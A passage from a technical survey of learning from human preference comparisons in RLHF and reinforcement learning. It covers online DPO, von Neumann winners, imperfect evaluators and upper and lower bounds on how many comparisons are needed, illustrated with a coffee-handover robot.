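A separate experiment did vary the opponent, using DPO without an optimistic term. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current model gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model, while drawing one from the starting model gave 89.4%. The average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63, respectively. The paper's table seems to swap these two rewards, since its main results list −0.02 for the first method. The gap is small in win rate but large in reward, as one would expect if both models beat a weak opponent most of the time.

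*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for pairs of responses whose features differ in ways that past comparisons have rarely covered. In the same setup, its algorithm, DEPO, reached a win rate of 74.1% on new prompts, against 73.2% for POPO. The margin was wider on programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and POPO solved 58.2%.

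DEPO's theorem doesn't remove the exponential factor. It assumes rewards linear in d features, with weights of length at most W, and bounds the loss in winning rate by a term of order e^(O(W))·d√T plus a smaller one. If the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space with strength at least γ, Zhang, Tang and colleagues replace d√T with √(dT/γ). The new term is never smaller than d√T, because feature differences have length at most 1 and γ therefore can't exceed 1/d. The replacement is thus not the improvement the paper describes, and the support for the bonus is mainly experimental.

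### The cost of a poor reference model

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study the exponential factor that comes from rare good responses. They show that ordinary online DPO can reduce the effect of this factor without an optimistic term. They measure coverage by how much the features of a model's responses vary in the directions that matter for the target policy. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated model covers the target better than the reference model did. Its next batch is therefore more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

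Let C now be the worst such coverage ratio at the start, and let B be an upper bound on the length of the policy's weight vector. Learning the weights to within ε from the reference model's responses alone can take about C/ε² comparisons. Online DPO needs about the larger of B²/ε² and C·log(B/ε). With C = 10,000, B = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 39,000 comparisons for online DPO, compared with 1 million from the reference model's responses alone. This calculation assumes that βB, which sets the scale of the rewards, is about 1. Otherwise the bound for online DPO gains a factor of e^(4βB), so it still grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

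A fixed penalty can also make optimism unnecessary, because the optimal policy still gives every response some probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for an agent that follows its current estimate. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which this agent's regret stays bounded however long it learns. The constants in such bounds can be enormous when the penalty is weak. According to *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, one bound for greedy sampling is of order e^(9/β)·(log T)². For β = 0.1, the first factor is about 10³⁹.

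An algorithm that makes few queries to the evaluator may still have to generate many responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that in the worst case a learner must sample from the model at least on the order of min(C⋆, e^(R/β)) times, where C⋆ is the largest ratio of the penalized optimum's probability for a response to the reference model's. If the reference model gives the right answer once in a million tries, the learner may need about a million samples to find it, although the evaluator doesn't have to judge them all. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries and runs in time polynomial in C⋆. The analysis uses numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues say that the algorithm extends readily to comparisons.

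These results measure success differently, which affects how they bear on regret in the original reward.

| Result | Measured against | Effect of large rewards |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | penalized optimum; reward alone if β is small | e^(4R) comparisons |
| SE-POPO | reward alone | R⁷ comparisons |
| Li and Yan | penalized optimum; reward alone if β = 0 | polynomial regret |
| Kim and colleagues | penalized optimum | factor of e^(4βB) |
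| Foster and colleagues | penalized optimum | few rewards, but up to e^(R/β) samples |
| DEPO | winning rate against the opponent | factor of e^(O(W)) |

### Random transitions bring the problem back

Deterministic transitions matter to both main algorithms. XPO relies on a link between a trajectory's reward and the policy's probabilities. If a cup slips by chance, the reward falls but the policy's probability of choosing those actions doesn't change, so the link no longer holds for every trajectory. Xie and colleagues allow unknown transitions as long as they are deterministic, and say that the DPO loss is unsuitable for random ones without further changes.

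SE-POPO's lemma compares single responses with the best response to the same prompt. A language model can learn to give that response every time, but a robot can't guarantee its best outcome because the result depends partly on chance. Two runs of the best policy may differ by 10 points, so improving the opponent doesn't guarantee close comparisons. The robot also has to weigh a small chance of a large loss against a likely small gain, and to do that it has to measure the large loss.

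A simple example shows that this can make exponential growth unavoidable. Suppose a robot can hand over coffee slowly or quickly. A slow handover always scores 0. A fast one has a 15/16 chance of going smoothly and scoring 1, and otherwise spills the coffee. The fast handover averages 0.31 if a spill scores −10 and −0.31 if it scores −20, so it is better than the slow one only in the first case. The robot knows the probabilities but not which spill score is correct.

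The two cases produce different answer probabilities only when exactly one of the two handovers spills. A spill that scores −10 beats a slow handover only once in 22,000 comparisons, and a smooth one even less often. A spill that scores −20 practically never wins. Until a spill wins, the robot has almost no evidence about which case it is in. If it compares fast handovers with slow ones, the first win by a spill takes about 350,000 episodes on average, and comparing two fast handovers takes longer. For most of that time, any algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two cases. With spills of −R and −2R and a suitably adjusted spill probability, the wait grows at least as fast as e^R.

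Some MDPs with random transitions therefore still have exponential growth, even if the agent knows the transition probabilities. It can be avoided when there are trajectories with intermediate scores. If the robot can also produce handovers that spill a little and score −1, −2 and so on, it can measure the large loss as a sum of small differences, each on the steep part of the curve. Known features can help in the same way, for example if the score is proportional to the amount of coffee spilled. Another option is to compare actions instead of outcomes, as Zhan and colleagues do. An evaluator who judged the decision to move fast by its average result would prefer the better action 58% of the time, so a few hundred answers would be enough to identify it.

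## What if no fixed reward explains the answers?

Every bound in the last section assumes that one hidden score explains all the answers, but people don't always answer that way. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments in which Amos Tversky showed that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raters also disagree with each other, and their tastes change. An agent can still learn from such answers, but it needs a new definition of the best policy, and the choice of definition affects how fast it can learn.

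### The von Neumann winner

Suppose that in the earlier circle of fast, smooth and quiet handovers, each handover always produces the same trajectory, and the person prefers fast to smooth 90% of the time, smooth to quiet 60%, and quiet to fast 70%. If the robot always uses the same handover, there is another one the person prefers more often than not. The robot can avoid this by choosing among the three at random with suitable probabilities.

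Let W(π, π′) be the probability that a trajectory of π beats one of π′. Suppose two players each choose a policy, and a player who chooses π against π′ receives a payoff of W(π, π′). A von Neumann winner is a policy π⋆ such that, if both players use it, neither gains by switching. Because the game is symmetric, W(π⋆, π) is then at least ½ for every π.

The duality gap measures how far two policies are from this equilibrium:

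gap(π₁, π₂) = max over π of W(π, π₂) − min over π of W(π₁, π).

If both players use the same policy, the gap is 2w − 1, where w is the best opponent's winning rate against that policy. So if the gap is at most ε, no opponent beats the policy more than ½ + ε/2 of the time.

| Handover | Beats fast | Beats smooth | Beats quiet | Duality gap if used alone | Share in the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
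| fast | 50% | 90% | 30% | 0.4 | 1/7 |
| smooth | 10% | 50% | 60% | 0.8 | 2/7 |
| quiet | 70% | 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 4/7 |

In a cycle of three, each policy's share in the winner is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Smooth beats quiet by 0.1, quiet beats fast by 0.2, and fast beats smooth by 0.4, so the shares of fast, smooth and quiet are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Against an opponent who always chooses fast, the mixture loses 0.4 × 2/7 through smooth and gains 0.2 × 4/7 through quiet, so the loss and gain cancel. They also cancel against the other two handovers.

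Even when a score explains the answers, the von Neumann winner can differ from the highest-scoring policy if transitions are random, as in the earlier examples.

The regret that Chen and colleagues bound for PbOP already uses this winner as its benchmark, since their assumption about the best policy always holds if policies can be random. However, an agent can have low regret by this measure without finding the winner. The mixture in the table beats each handover exactly half the time, so an agent that always chose smooth would have zero regret, even though fast beats smooth 90% of the time. A small duality gap rules out always choosing smooth.

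### Two learners playing each other

Wang and colleagues find a von Neumann winner by turning the problem into a game between two players, each of whom acts in an independent copy of the MDP and sees only that copy. The evaluator compares the two trajectories to decide who wins. Both policies in any equilibrium of this game are von Neumann winners. If a player could watch the other copy and react to it, the equilibrium might require behaviour that is impossible in the original task.

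The game is easiest to solve if the evaluator looks only at the final state, for example when judging how clean a robot has left a kitchen. Each player can then use an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which the transitions stay the same but the reward function can change arbitrarily between episodes. Such an algorithm has low regret compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In each episode, both players run their current policies and the evaluator compares the two final states. The winner gets a reward of 1 for its last action, and all other rewards are 0.

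This is the Sparring method for dueling bandits, extended to many steps and run with learners that tolerate changing rewards.

Suppose each learner's regret over T episodes is at most βT^(1−c). The two rewards in an episode always add up to 1, so adding the two regret guarantees shows that the learners' average policies have a duality gap of at most 2β/T^c. Here, an average policy means one drawn at random from all those the learner has used. Using one learner's average policy on both sides at most doubles the gap. An ε-approximate winner therefore takes

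T = (4β/ε)^(1/c)

episodes, with one comparison in each.

For small state spaces, an existing algorithm has regret of about √(S²AH³T), which gives about S²AH³/ε² episodes, S times as many as P2R needs with an efficient reward-based algorithm. For S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 200 million episodes, or 3.2 billion with the factor of 16 from the formula. For linear MDPs, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ episodes, so halving ε multiplies it by 128. The algorithms for both settings are efficient to run, unlike PbOP.

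The same addition also bounds regret. Any fixed policy's winning margins over both learners' policies sum to at most 2βT^(1−c), or about √T in a small environment. Regret is measured against every fixed policy, not just the von Neumann winner, so an agent that always chose smooth would have high regret against fast.

The average policy is awkward to use because it is a random draw from a huge collection. In small environments, the agent can run it repeatedly, record how often it takes each action in each state, and then choose actions with those frequencies. This works because only the distribution of final states matters. (The paper says that about SA/ε² runs are enough, but its proof needs H² times as many.)

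If the person also cares about what happens along the way, the state has to include it. Tracking whether there have been zero, one, or at least two jolts triples the number of states and multiplies the number of episodes by nine.

### Preferences over whole trajectories

When preferences can depend on the whole trajectory in any way, Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE, the optimistic method behind P-OMLE. The agent now keeps a set of plausible combinations of a transition model and a preference function, with no reward function. In each episode, it:

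1. picks the policy with the highest winning rate against its worst opponent, under the most favourable remaining combination;
2. picks the opponent that makes this policy's winning rate as low as possible, under the least favourable combination;
3. runs both policies, asks for one comparison, and updates the set.

At the end, it returns a random draw from the policies chosen in step 1.

A von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the optimistic prediction in step 1 is at least ½. The policy's true winning rate against its worst opponent is no lower than the pessimistic prediction in step 2. The policy therefore falls short of ½ by at most the difference between two plausible predictions for the pair the agent is about to run. If the policy may be easy to beat, these predictions are far apart, and the next episode is informative because it helps show which is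 wrong.

The guarantee requires the true transitions and preferences to belong to known classes. The transition class must also satisfy a condition similar to a limited eluder dimension: models that predict the trajectories of past policies well can't keep making large errors on new ones. Small environments meet this condition, as do some in which the agent sees only part of the state. If no extra exploratory runs are necessary, about

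(d_P log|P| + d_F log|F|)/ε²

episodes are enough, where |P| and |F| are the numbers of transition models and preference functions, and d_P and d_F measure their complexity.

Without any structure in the preferences, d_F is very large. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are 524,288 trajectories from a fixed start. These form about 137 billion pairs, each of which could have its own winning probability. The agent also has to search over all policies with memory, all opponents and all remaining models. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* studies a different setting, the Markov decision contest. It proves that, in this setting, policies that use only the current state do as well as those with memory, and that an optimal policy can be computed exactly in polynomial time.

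### Several imperfect evaluators

A von Neumann winner treats every answer as a valid preference. Shi and colleagues instead assume that there is a correct score and that the evaluators sometimes depart from it. As before, M evaluators independently compare each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Let pₜ be the probability that an ideal evaluator would prefer the new trajectory, and pₜᵐ the probability that evaluator m does. The imperfection budget ω limits the total deviation of every evaluator:

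Σₜ |pₜᵐ − pₜ| ≤ ω for each m.

Regret here is the agent's shortfall in its probability of beating the reference, so it is at most T.

The budget has to hold for any sequence of policies the agent might run. If an evaluator's preferences are fixed, their average deviation under any single policy can therefore be at most ω/T. With ω = 1,000 and a million episodes, that is a tenth of a percentage point. Covering a rater who always cares too much about speed requires a budget proportional to T, and the bound then allows linear regret. The model therefore suits evaluators who lapse occasionally better than those who disagree persistently.

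The algorithm, RL-MSIP, repeats four steps:

1. It fits a reward function to all the labels, giving less weight to comparisons about which it was very uncertain when it made them.
2. It fits the transitions by value-targeted regression, as PbOP does, with similar weights.
3. It runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the reference.
4. It thins out the data by keeping the most influential observations and a random sample of the rest, whose weights it increases to compensate.

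A label on an unfamiliar kind of trajectory can change the estimate a lot, so a small bias does the most harm there. The weights in step 1 protect against this, but ordinary least squares does not. Shi and colleagues use a result about corrupted bandits to show that an optimistic agent that weights all the labels equally can have regret of order ω√T. For ω = 500 and a million episodes, ω√T is half the largest possible regret.

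If the transitions are known and the scores are linear in d features, RL-MSIP's regret is at most of order

d√(T/M) + dω.

If the agent also has to learn the transitions, and they follow a linear mixture model with d_P features, the bound gains the terms ωHd_P and H·√(d_P³T). The second term doesn't shrink as M grows, but the paper's abstract leaves it out and gives the regret as √(T/M) + ω.

Adding evaluators reduces the noise, because the average of M independent labels has a variance of at most 1/(4M), but it doesn't remove a bias that the evaluators share. If the true winning rate is 55% but every evaluator answers at random, the labels from a thousand evaluators will still average about 50%. Biases in opposite directions would cancel, but the budget doesn't guarantee that the evaluators' biases will have opposite directions.

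If we ignore d and constants, the bound for a million episodes with ω = 500 is 1,500 with one evaluator, 1,000 with four, and 600 with a hundred. Once the number of evaluators M exceeds T/ω², which is four here, imperfection contributes more to the bound than noise.

A lower bound of order

max(√(dHT/M), ω),

capped at T, shows that no algorithm can avoid either effect. The proof has two parts. For the noise, one of d actions beats the reference slightly more than half the time and the others exactly half the time. If the advantage is about √(d/(MT)), the agent can't reliably find the better action within T episodes, so it loses about √(dT/M). The paper works this out only for H = 1, and cites standard constructions for the factor √H.

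In the example for evaluator imperfection, one of two actions beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and the other with probability ½, but every evaluator answers at random. The evaluators deviate from the true probability by ω/T each time the agent takes the better action, so their total deviation over T rounds is at most ω, which is within the budget. Their labels contain no information about which action is better, so the agent picks the worse one half the time on average, and its regret is about ω/2 however many evaluators there are.

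RL-MSIP also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. Setting the limit to √(T/M) doesn't change the rate of growth when transitions are known, and it covers every smaller budget. If the true budget is larger, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Preferences that change between episodes

Tsuchiya and colleagues do not assume a correct evaluator and let preferences change arbitrarily between episodes. In every state it visits, their agent chooses two of K actions and observes one noisy comparison between them, instead of a comparison between whole trajectories. For example, a website shows a user two items, records which one they click, and moves to a new state that can depend on both items.

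An option's Borda score in a state is its probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from all K options. The loss at each step is 1 minus the average Borda score of the two options shown, and regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed policy.

Some option always has the highest Borda score, but a von Neumann winner may not favor that option. If the three handovers are the options in a single state, fast scores highest at 0.567, followed by quiet at 0.533 and smooth at 0.400, yet the von Neumann winner gives fast the smallest share. The Borda ranking also depends on which options are available. Adding an exact copy of quiet lowers fast to 0.500 and quiet to 0.525, which puts quiet first. A von Neumann winner would divide quiet's share between the two copies.

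When the agent knows the transitions, the best achievable regret is of order

(H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors and never more than HT. S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur.

The algorithm that achieves this chooses how often to visit each state and show each pair, favouring choices that would have had low losses so far. In each state it visits, with probability ρ, it compares two options drawn uniformly at random, and it estimates Borda scores only from these comparisons. A single random comparison gives an unbiased estimate for all K options. The estimate of option i's score minus 1 is −K if i is on the left and loses, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then divides this estimate by the probability of having made a random comparison in that state.

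With a learning rate η, and up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

H/η + ηSKT/ρ + ρH²T.

The last term is the regret added by the random comparisons. Making them less often reduces this regret but makes the estimates noisier, which increases the middle term. Setting ρ to order (SK/(H³T))^(1/3) best balances the two terms and gives the rate above.

### Why the rate is slower than √T

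Suppose two good options differ in value by ε. If hidden scores explain the answers and the link function isn't too flat, the agent can find the better option by comparing the two directly about 1/ε² times. Each comparison adds at most about ε to the regret, for a total of about 1/ε. If the agent never identifies the better option, its regret is about εT. The hardest case is when these two amounts are equal, at ε = 1/√T, which gives a regret of about √T.

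Comparing two good options directly may not show which has the higher Borda score. Quiet beats fast 70% of the time, but fast has the higher score because it does much better against smooth. To learn this, the agent has to keep showing smooth, the worst option. Each informative comparison then adds a fixed amount of regret instead of ε, so finding the better option adds about 1/ε² in total. This equals εT when ε = T^(−1/3), which gives regret of about T^(2/3).

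These comparisons add even more regret in the lower bound's example, where every comparison that helps identify the best option also sends the agent to bad states for the rest of the episode. The added regret is proportional to the episode length H. If the options shown didn't affect the next state, the optimal regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 2.2 for ten-step episodes.

Learning the transitions adds terms of order HSK√T and HS⁴K². They grow more slowly with T but can be very large. With ten steps, 20 states at each step and five options, S = 200 and HS⁴K² is 400 billion. In that case, the bound is no better than HT until T reaches about 40 billion episodes.

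The slower rate comes from using Borda scores, not from changing preferences. The lower bound holds even when preferences stay the same across episodes. And if the evaluator compares final states, the two adversarial learners keep their √T bound on winning margins even when preferences change in every episode, because they already allow for changing rewards. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave changing preferences over whole trajectories to future work.

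## How few comparisons can any algorithm manage with?

Most of the bounds so far are upper bounds, which limit how many episodes or questions a particular algorithm needs. A lower bound is a number of episodes or questions that every algorithm needs on some problem of a given kind. If the two agree, further research can improve only constants and logarithms. The last section covered the lower bounds of Shi and colleagues for imperfect evaluators and of Tsuchiya and colleagues for Borda scores. This section assumes that one fixed reward explains all the answers.

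### Two environments that are hard to tell apart

The standard proof uses two environments that produce nearly the same answers but have different best policies. Suppose a robot can hold a cup by the handle or by the rim. The handle scores 0.1 more than the rim in the first environment and 0.1 less in the second. A Bradley-Terry evaluator prefers the handle 52.5% of the time in the first environment and 47.5% in the second.

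The KL divergence between these two answer distributions measures how much one answer helps to tell the environments apart. It is (0.525 − 0.475) × log(0.525/0.475) ≈ 0.005 per answer, and it adds up across answers, however the agent chooses its questions. To pick the right grip with probability 90% in both environments, an agent needs a total divergence of at least 0.8 × log 9 ≈ 1.76, so it must ask at least 352 questions. If the grips differ by 0.05 instead of 0.1, it needs four times as many, because the divergence grows with the square of the difference.

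Suppose an agent can choose among A grips, one of which is better than the rest by ε. Comparing two of the other grips gives either result with equal probability, so the agent has to test each grip, which takes on the order of A/ε² comparisons. If each episode starts at random in one of S situations, each with its own best grip, the number rises to the order of SA/ε².

Xu and colleagues get the same bound for small MDPs by adapting a result about learning from rewards. When total reward is at most 1, any algorithm needs on the order of SA/ε² comparisons and HSA/ε² environment steps. PPS, their algorithm that uses a simulator, needs about H²SA/ε² comparisons and H³SA/ε² steps. Both exceed the lower bounds by a factor of H², which is 100 for ten-step episodes.

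The factor comes from making every action accurate to within ε/H. Agents that see a reward at every step can avoid this. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the settled rate for small environments as SAH³/ε² episodes, with rewards of up to 1 per step. This becomes SA/ε² episodes if we count states as Xu and colleagues do and limit each reward to 1/H. But these agents see H rewards per episode instead of one bit, and a lower bound borrowed from the reward setting doesn't account for that difference.

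### Turning labels into comparisons

Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound with a reduction that runs in the opposite direction to the Preference-to-Reward interface. They start from once-per-episode feedback, where each trajectory gets a label of success or failure, and use it to simulate an evaluator:

1. Ask a comparison-based algorithm for its next two policies, run each once, and collect both labels.
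2. If only one trajectory succeeded, report it as the winner.
3. If the labels are the same, flip a fair coin.

If the two trajectories succeed with probabilities g and g′, the first one wins with probability

g(1 − g′) + ½[gg′ + (1 − g)(1 − g′)] = ½ + ½(g − g′).

For example, if two trajectories have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the first wins 60% of the time. The algorithm receives exactly the answers that an evaluator with a linear link would give. The best policy's winning margin over another policy is half the difference in their success rates, so winning margins that add up to R correspond to 2R lost successes. Any algorithm that learns well from comparisons therefore also learns well from labels, and a lower bound for labels also holds for comparisons, up to a constant factor.

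For labels, Chen and colleagues prove that regret is at least of order (d_P + d_F)√T, where d_P and d_F are the numbers of features for the transitions and the preferences. A simple example shows why regret can grow in proportion to the number of features. Suppose the robot makes d yes-or-no choices per episode, and its success probability is ½, plus Δ for each right choice and minus Δ for each wrong one. Reversing the right answer to one choice changes the success probability by 2Δ. The KL divergence between the distributions of all T labels before and after the reversal is about 8TΔ², which is ½ if Δ = 1/(4√T). This is so little evidence that the robot gets each choice wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the possible environments. Each mistake lowers the success probability by 2Δ, so the regret is at least about d × ¼ × 2Δ × T = d√T/8.

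PbOP's upper bound for linear models is d_P√(HT) + d_F√T. It matches the lower bound in T and in both numbers of features, but its transition term is larger by a factor of √H. Chen and colleagues suspect that the upper bound is loose, and that an analysis based on the actual variance of the data, instead of the largest possible variance, would improve it. The lower bound doesn't show how regret must depend on κ, because the simulated evaluator has a linear link with a slope of ½.

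The yes-or-no example also narrows the gap for small MDPs. Let the choices be the H steps of an episode, each with one state and two actions. If each mistake lowers the policy's value by a few times ε/H, an ε-optimal policy must get most of the choices right, which takes on the order of H²/ε² comparisons. The formula SA/ε² gives only 2H/ε² here. At least one of the two factors of H in PPS's bound is therefore unavoidable in this environment.

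*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) studies agents that see only the total reward of each episode, in small environments where rewards may change between episodes. When the agent knows the transitions and SA is at least H², the best achievable regret is of order H²√(SAT). With per-step rewards it is of order H√(SAT), so seeing only totals multiplies the regret by H.

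### An exponential gap

These gaps are all powers of H or S. The gap between trajectory scores and per-step rewards is far larger. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove this exponential gap with a problem that has only two steps and known transitions.

In terms of the handover robot, the first action is a choice among N grips. A vector a of length 1 with d entries describes each grip, and one of these vectors, v, is the ideal grip. The closer a grip is to the ideal one, the more easily the robot lifts the cup in step 1, but the more awkwardly it lets go in step 2. The average rewards are

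- step 1: ⅓[1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − ⅔)];
- step 2: ⅓[1 − a·v].

The two a·v terms cancel in the total, leaving ⅔ + ⅓ max(0, a·v − ⅔). The grips are far enough apart that a·v is at most ⅔ for every grip except the ideal one, so the others all score exactly ⅔. The ideal grip scores about 0.78.

An agent that sees the reward of step 2 gets a noisy measurement of a·v from every grip it tries, so it can estimate the d unknown numbers in about d²/ε² episodes. An agent that sees only the total learns nothing from a wrong grip except that it is wrong, so it has to try the grips one by one. A space of d dimensions has room for at least 1.5^(d/2) such grips. With d = 100, the agent therefore needs at least on the order of 640 million episodes to get within 0.1 of the best score, compared with about a million, ignoring constants, if it sees per-step rewards.

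Comparing trajectories doesn't help. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any two wrong grips have the same score, so each wins half the time, and even the ideal grip beats a wrong one only 53% of the time.

The max term causes the difficulty, because without it the rewards of both steps, and therefore their sum, would be linear in the same d features. Each step's reward is still easy to learn with the max term, but the eluder dimension of their sum is about N, as in the earlier example of the person with one favourite grip.

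This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that preferences are little harder to learn from than rewards. Their Preference-to-Reward interface turns trajectory comparisons only into trajectory scores, which are already exponentially hard to learn from in this setting. Together, the interface and Chen and colleagues' reduction show that comparisons and trajectory scores are about equally hard to learn from, apart from factors such as κ. Both are exponentially harder to learn from here than per-step rewards.

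### When trajectory feedback is enough

Chen, Jia and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such cases. The condition uses a coverability coefficient C like XPO's, but defined for the state-action pairs at each step instead of whole trajectories. In a small environment, C is at most SA because the uniform distribution meets the requirement, even though the number of trajectories may be enormous. In the grip example, C is N because the robot can reach any of N states with certainty.

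If total reward is at most 1, their algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from trajectory scores in about

CH³ log M/ε²

episodes, where M is the size of the largest function class that the agent uses. This is only about H times the corresponding bound for per-step rewards. The classes must contain the true reward and value functions, and they must also be rich enough to represent the result of applying the Bellman equation to any candidate. The grip example needs on the order of N/ε² episodes, so no algorithm can avoid the factor C in general.

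Text generation can have a very large C, because each distinct beginning of a text is a separate state. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers models that write strings of H binary symbols and receive a reward only for the finished string. Getting close to the penalized optimum can take on the order of 2^H reward evaluations, or about a million for H = 20.

In each round, the algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues looks for a value function and a reward function that predict a high value, nearly satisfy the Bellman equation, and fit the observed totals. For each h from 1 to H, it runs the resulting policy for h steps and finishes the episode with a fixed reference policy. Runs that switch after h − 1 steps and after h steps collect the same average reward before step h, so the average difference between their totals shows the effect of following the new policy for one more step.

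The paper gives an example in which an agent that fits the reward function first can get trapped. In this example, only the last action matters. For the robot, that action could be releasing the cup or waiting.

| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, release | Step 2, wait | Total, release | Total, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

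If the robot has always waited, the totals it has seen average 0.39 and fit both reward functions equally well. If it selects the false one, waiting looks best, so it never tries releasing the cup and loses 0.01 in every episode. Optimism about values doesn't help once the agent has fixed the reward function. An agent that chooses the value function and reward function together will eventually favour the true reward function, because the best total under it is 0.40, compared with 0.39 under the false one, and will try releasing the cup.

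With deterministic transitions, the reward of a step equals the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so the agent can fit value functions directly to the totals without a separate reward function.

To learn from comparisons, the algorithm compares each new trajectory with one from the reference policy and fits the reward by logistic regression. It also subtracts the reference policy's predicted score from the value it maximizes, for the same reason as P-OMLE. The bound has the same form as for trajectory scores, but it omits a constant that depends on the evaluator. If the logistic function applies to β times the score difference, this constant is 4e^(2β)/β² in the proof. It is about 30 for β = 1 and 19 million for β = 10, so coverability doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the size of score differences.

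### How many labels does a particular problem need?

Worst-case bounds can be far too high for an easy problem. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead ask how many labels a given set of pairs requires. The agent has a fixed collection of pairs, such as recorded handovers, and must determine which member of each pair is better. Score differences are linear in d known features, and the link is logistic.

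Standard designs, including the D-optimal one used by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, reduce the agent's overall uncertainty about the weights. But the agent can rank a pair once the confidence interval for its score difference excludes zero, however wide the interval is. Zhao and Jun therefore focus questions on pairs whose intervals still contain zero.

The difficulty measure ρ⋆ is based on a ratio for each pair, which depends on how the agent divides its questions among the pairs. The ratio is the variance of the agent's estimate of the pair's score difference, per question asked, divided by the square of the true difference. The hardest pair has the largest ratio, and ρ⋆ is the smallest value of that largest ratio over all possible divisions.

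Suppose each of ten pairs tests a different feature. The scores differ by 1 in nine pairs and by 0.1 in the tenth. Because the features are separate, the pairs' requirements add up, giving ρ⋆ ≈ 9 × 5.1 + 4.0/0.1² ≈ 447. Dividing the questions equally would raise the largest ratio to about 4,000, because the agent would ask about every easy pair as often as the hard one.

For an error probability of δ, any algorithm that works on all such problems needs at least (8/κ)ρ⋆ log(1/(2.4δ)) comparisons on average, which is about 2,600 in the example when δ = 0.01. The upper bound for Zhao and Jun's algorithm is of order ρ⋆ log(1/δ), plus a start-up phase of order κd² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The leading terms differ by a factor of κ/8, which is small in this example but about 2,750 when score differences can reach 10. The algorithm also has to repeat all its main comparisons at the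 end, because its confidence bound doesn't apply to comparisons chosen based on earlier results.

Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, prove a similar bound for regret. They consider small environments with known transitions, where the agent sees one noisy total per trajectory. Let Δ(s, a) be the value the agent loses by taking action a in state s instead of the best action. When the reward distribution is fixed, regret must grow at least as fast as log T times the sum of 1/Δ(s, a) over all suboptimal actions in states the best policy can reach. Their algorithm matches this rate if the best policy can reach every state. By the reduction of Chen and colleagues, the lower bound also holds for comparisons with a linear link. BSAD's regret bound also grows like log T, but it contains the much larger factor 1/(Δ²p²).

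### Where the bounds meet

Some of the sharpest results concern agents that can't explore. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies an agent that has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each with a total score. If the recordings cover the best policy well, the agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² of them, compared with at least H³/ε² when they include per-step rewards. The extra factor of H arises even without exploration or unknown transitions, since the hard example is a chain with one state per step and two actions. Each choice is worth about ε/H, but the noise in a total can be as large as H, so detecting the effect of one choice takes about H²/(ε/H)² = H⁴/ε² totals. With Bradley-Terry comparisons, the leading term of the upper bound depends on H and coverage in the same way, apart from constants of the preference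 model.

These rates hold only when the score is a sum over steps. If an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie show that the agent may need on the order of 2^H recordings, even with good coverage. For H = 20, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least about 260,000 recordings.

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. Total reward is at most 1 in the rows for comparisons with a simulator and for coverability C, while reward can be as high as 1 per step in the rows for small MDPs with per-step rewards or trajectory totals.

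| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MDP, per-step rewards | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH³/ε² episodes | none |
| Small MDP, comparisons with a simulator | SA/ε² comparisons | H²SA/ε² comparisons | H², or H with one state per step |
| The same, counted in steps | HSA/ε² steps | H³SA/ε² steps | H² |
| Linear mixture model, linear preferences | regret (d_P + d_F)√T | regret d_P√(HT) + d_F√T | √H in the transition part |
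| Small MDP, trajectory totals, known transitions | regret H²√(SAT) | regret H²√(SAT) | none if SA ≥ H² |
| Small MDP, trajectory totals, unknown transitions | regret H²√(SAT) | regret H³S√(AT) | H√S |
| Trajectory scores, coverability C | C/ε² episodes | CH³ log M/ε² episodes | H³ log M |
| Labels for a fixed set of pairs | (8/κ)ρ⋆ log(1/δ) questions | ρ⋆ log(1/δ) + κd² questions | κ/8, plus the start-up cost |
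| Recorded trajectories with total scores, good coverage | H⁴/ε² trajectories | H⁴/ε² trajectories | none |
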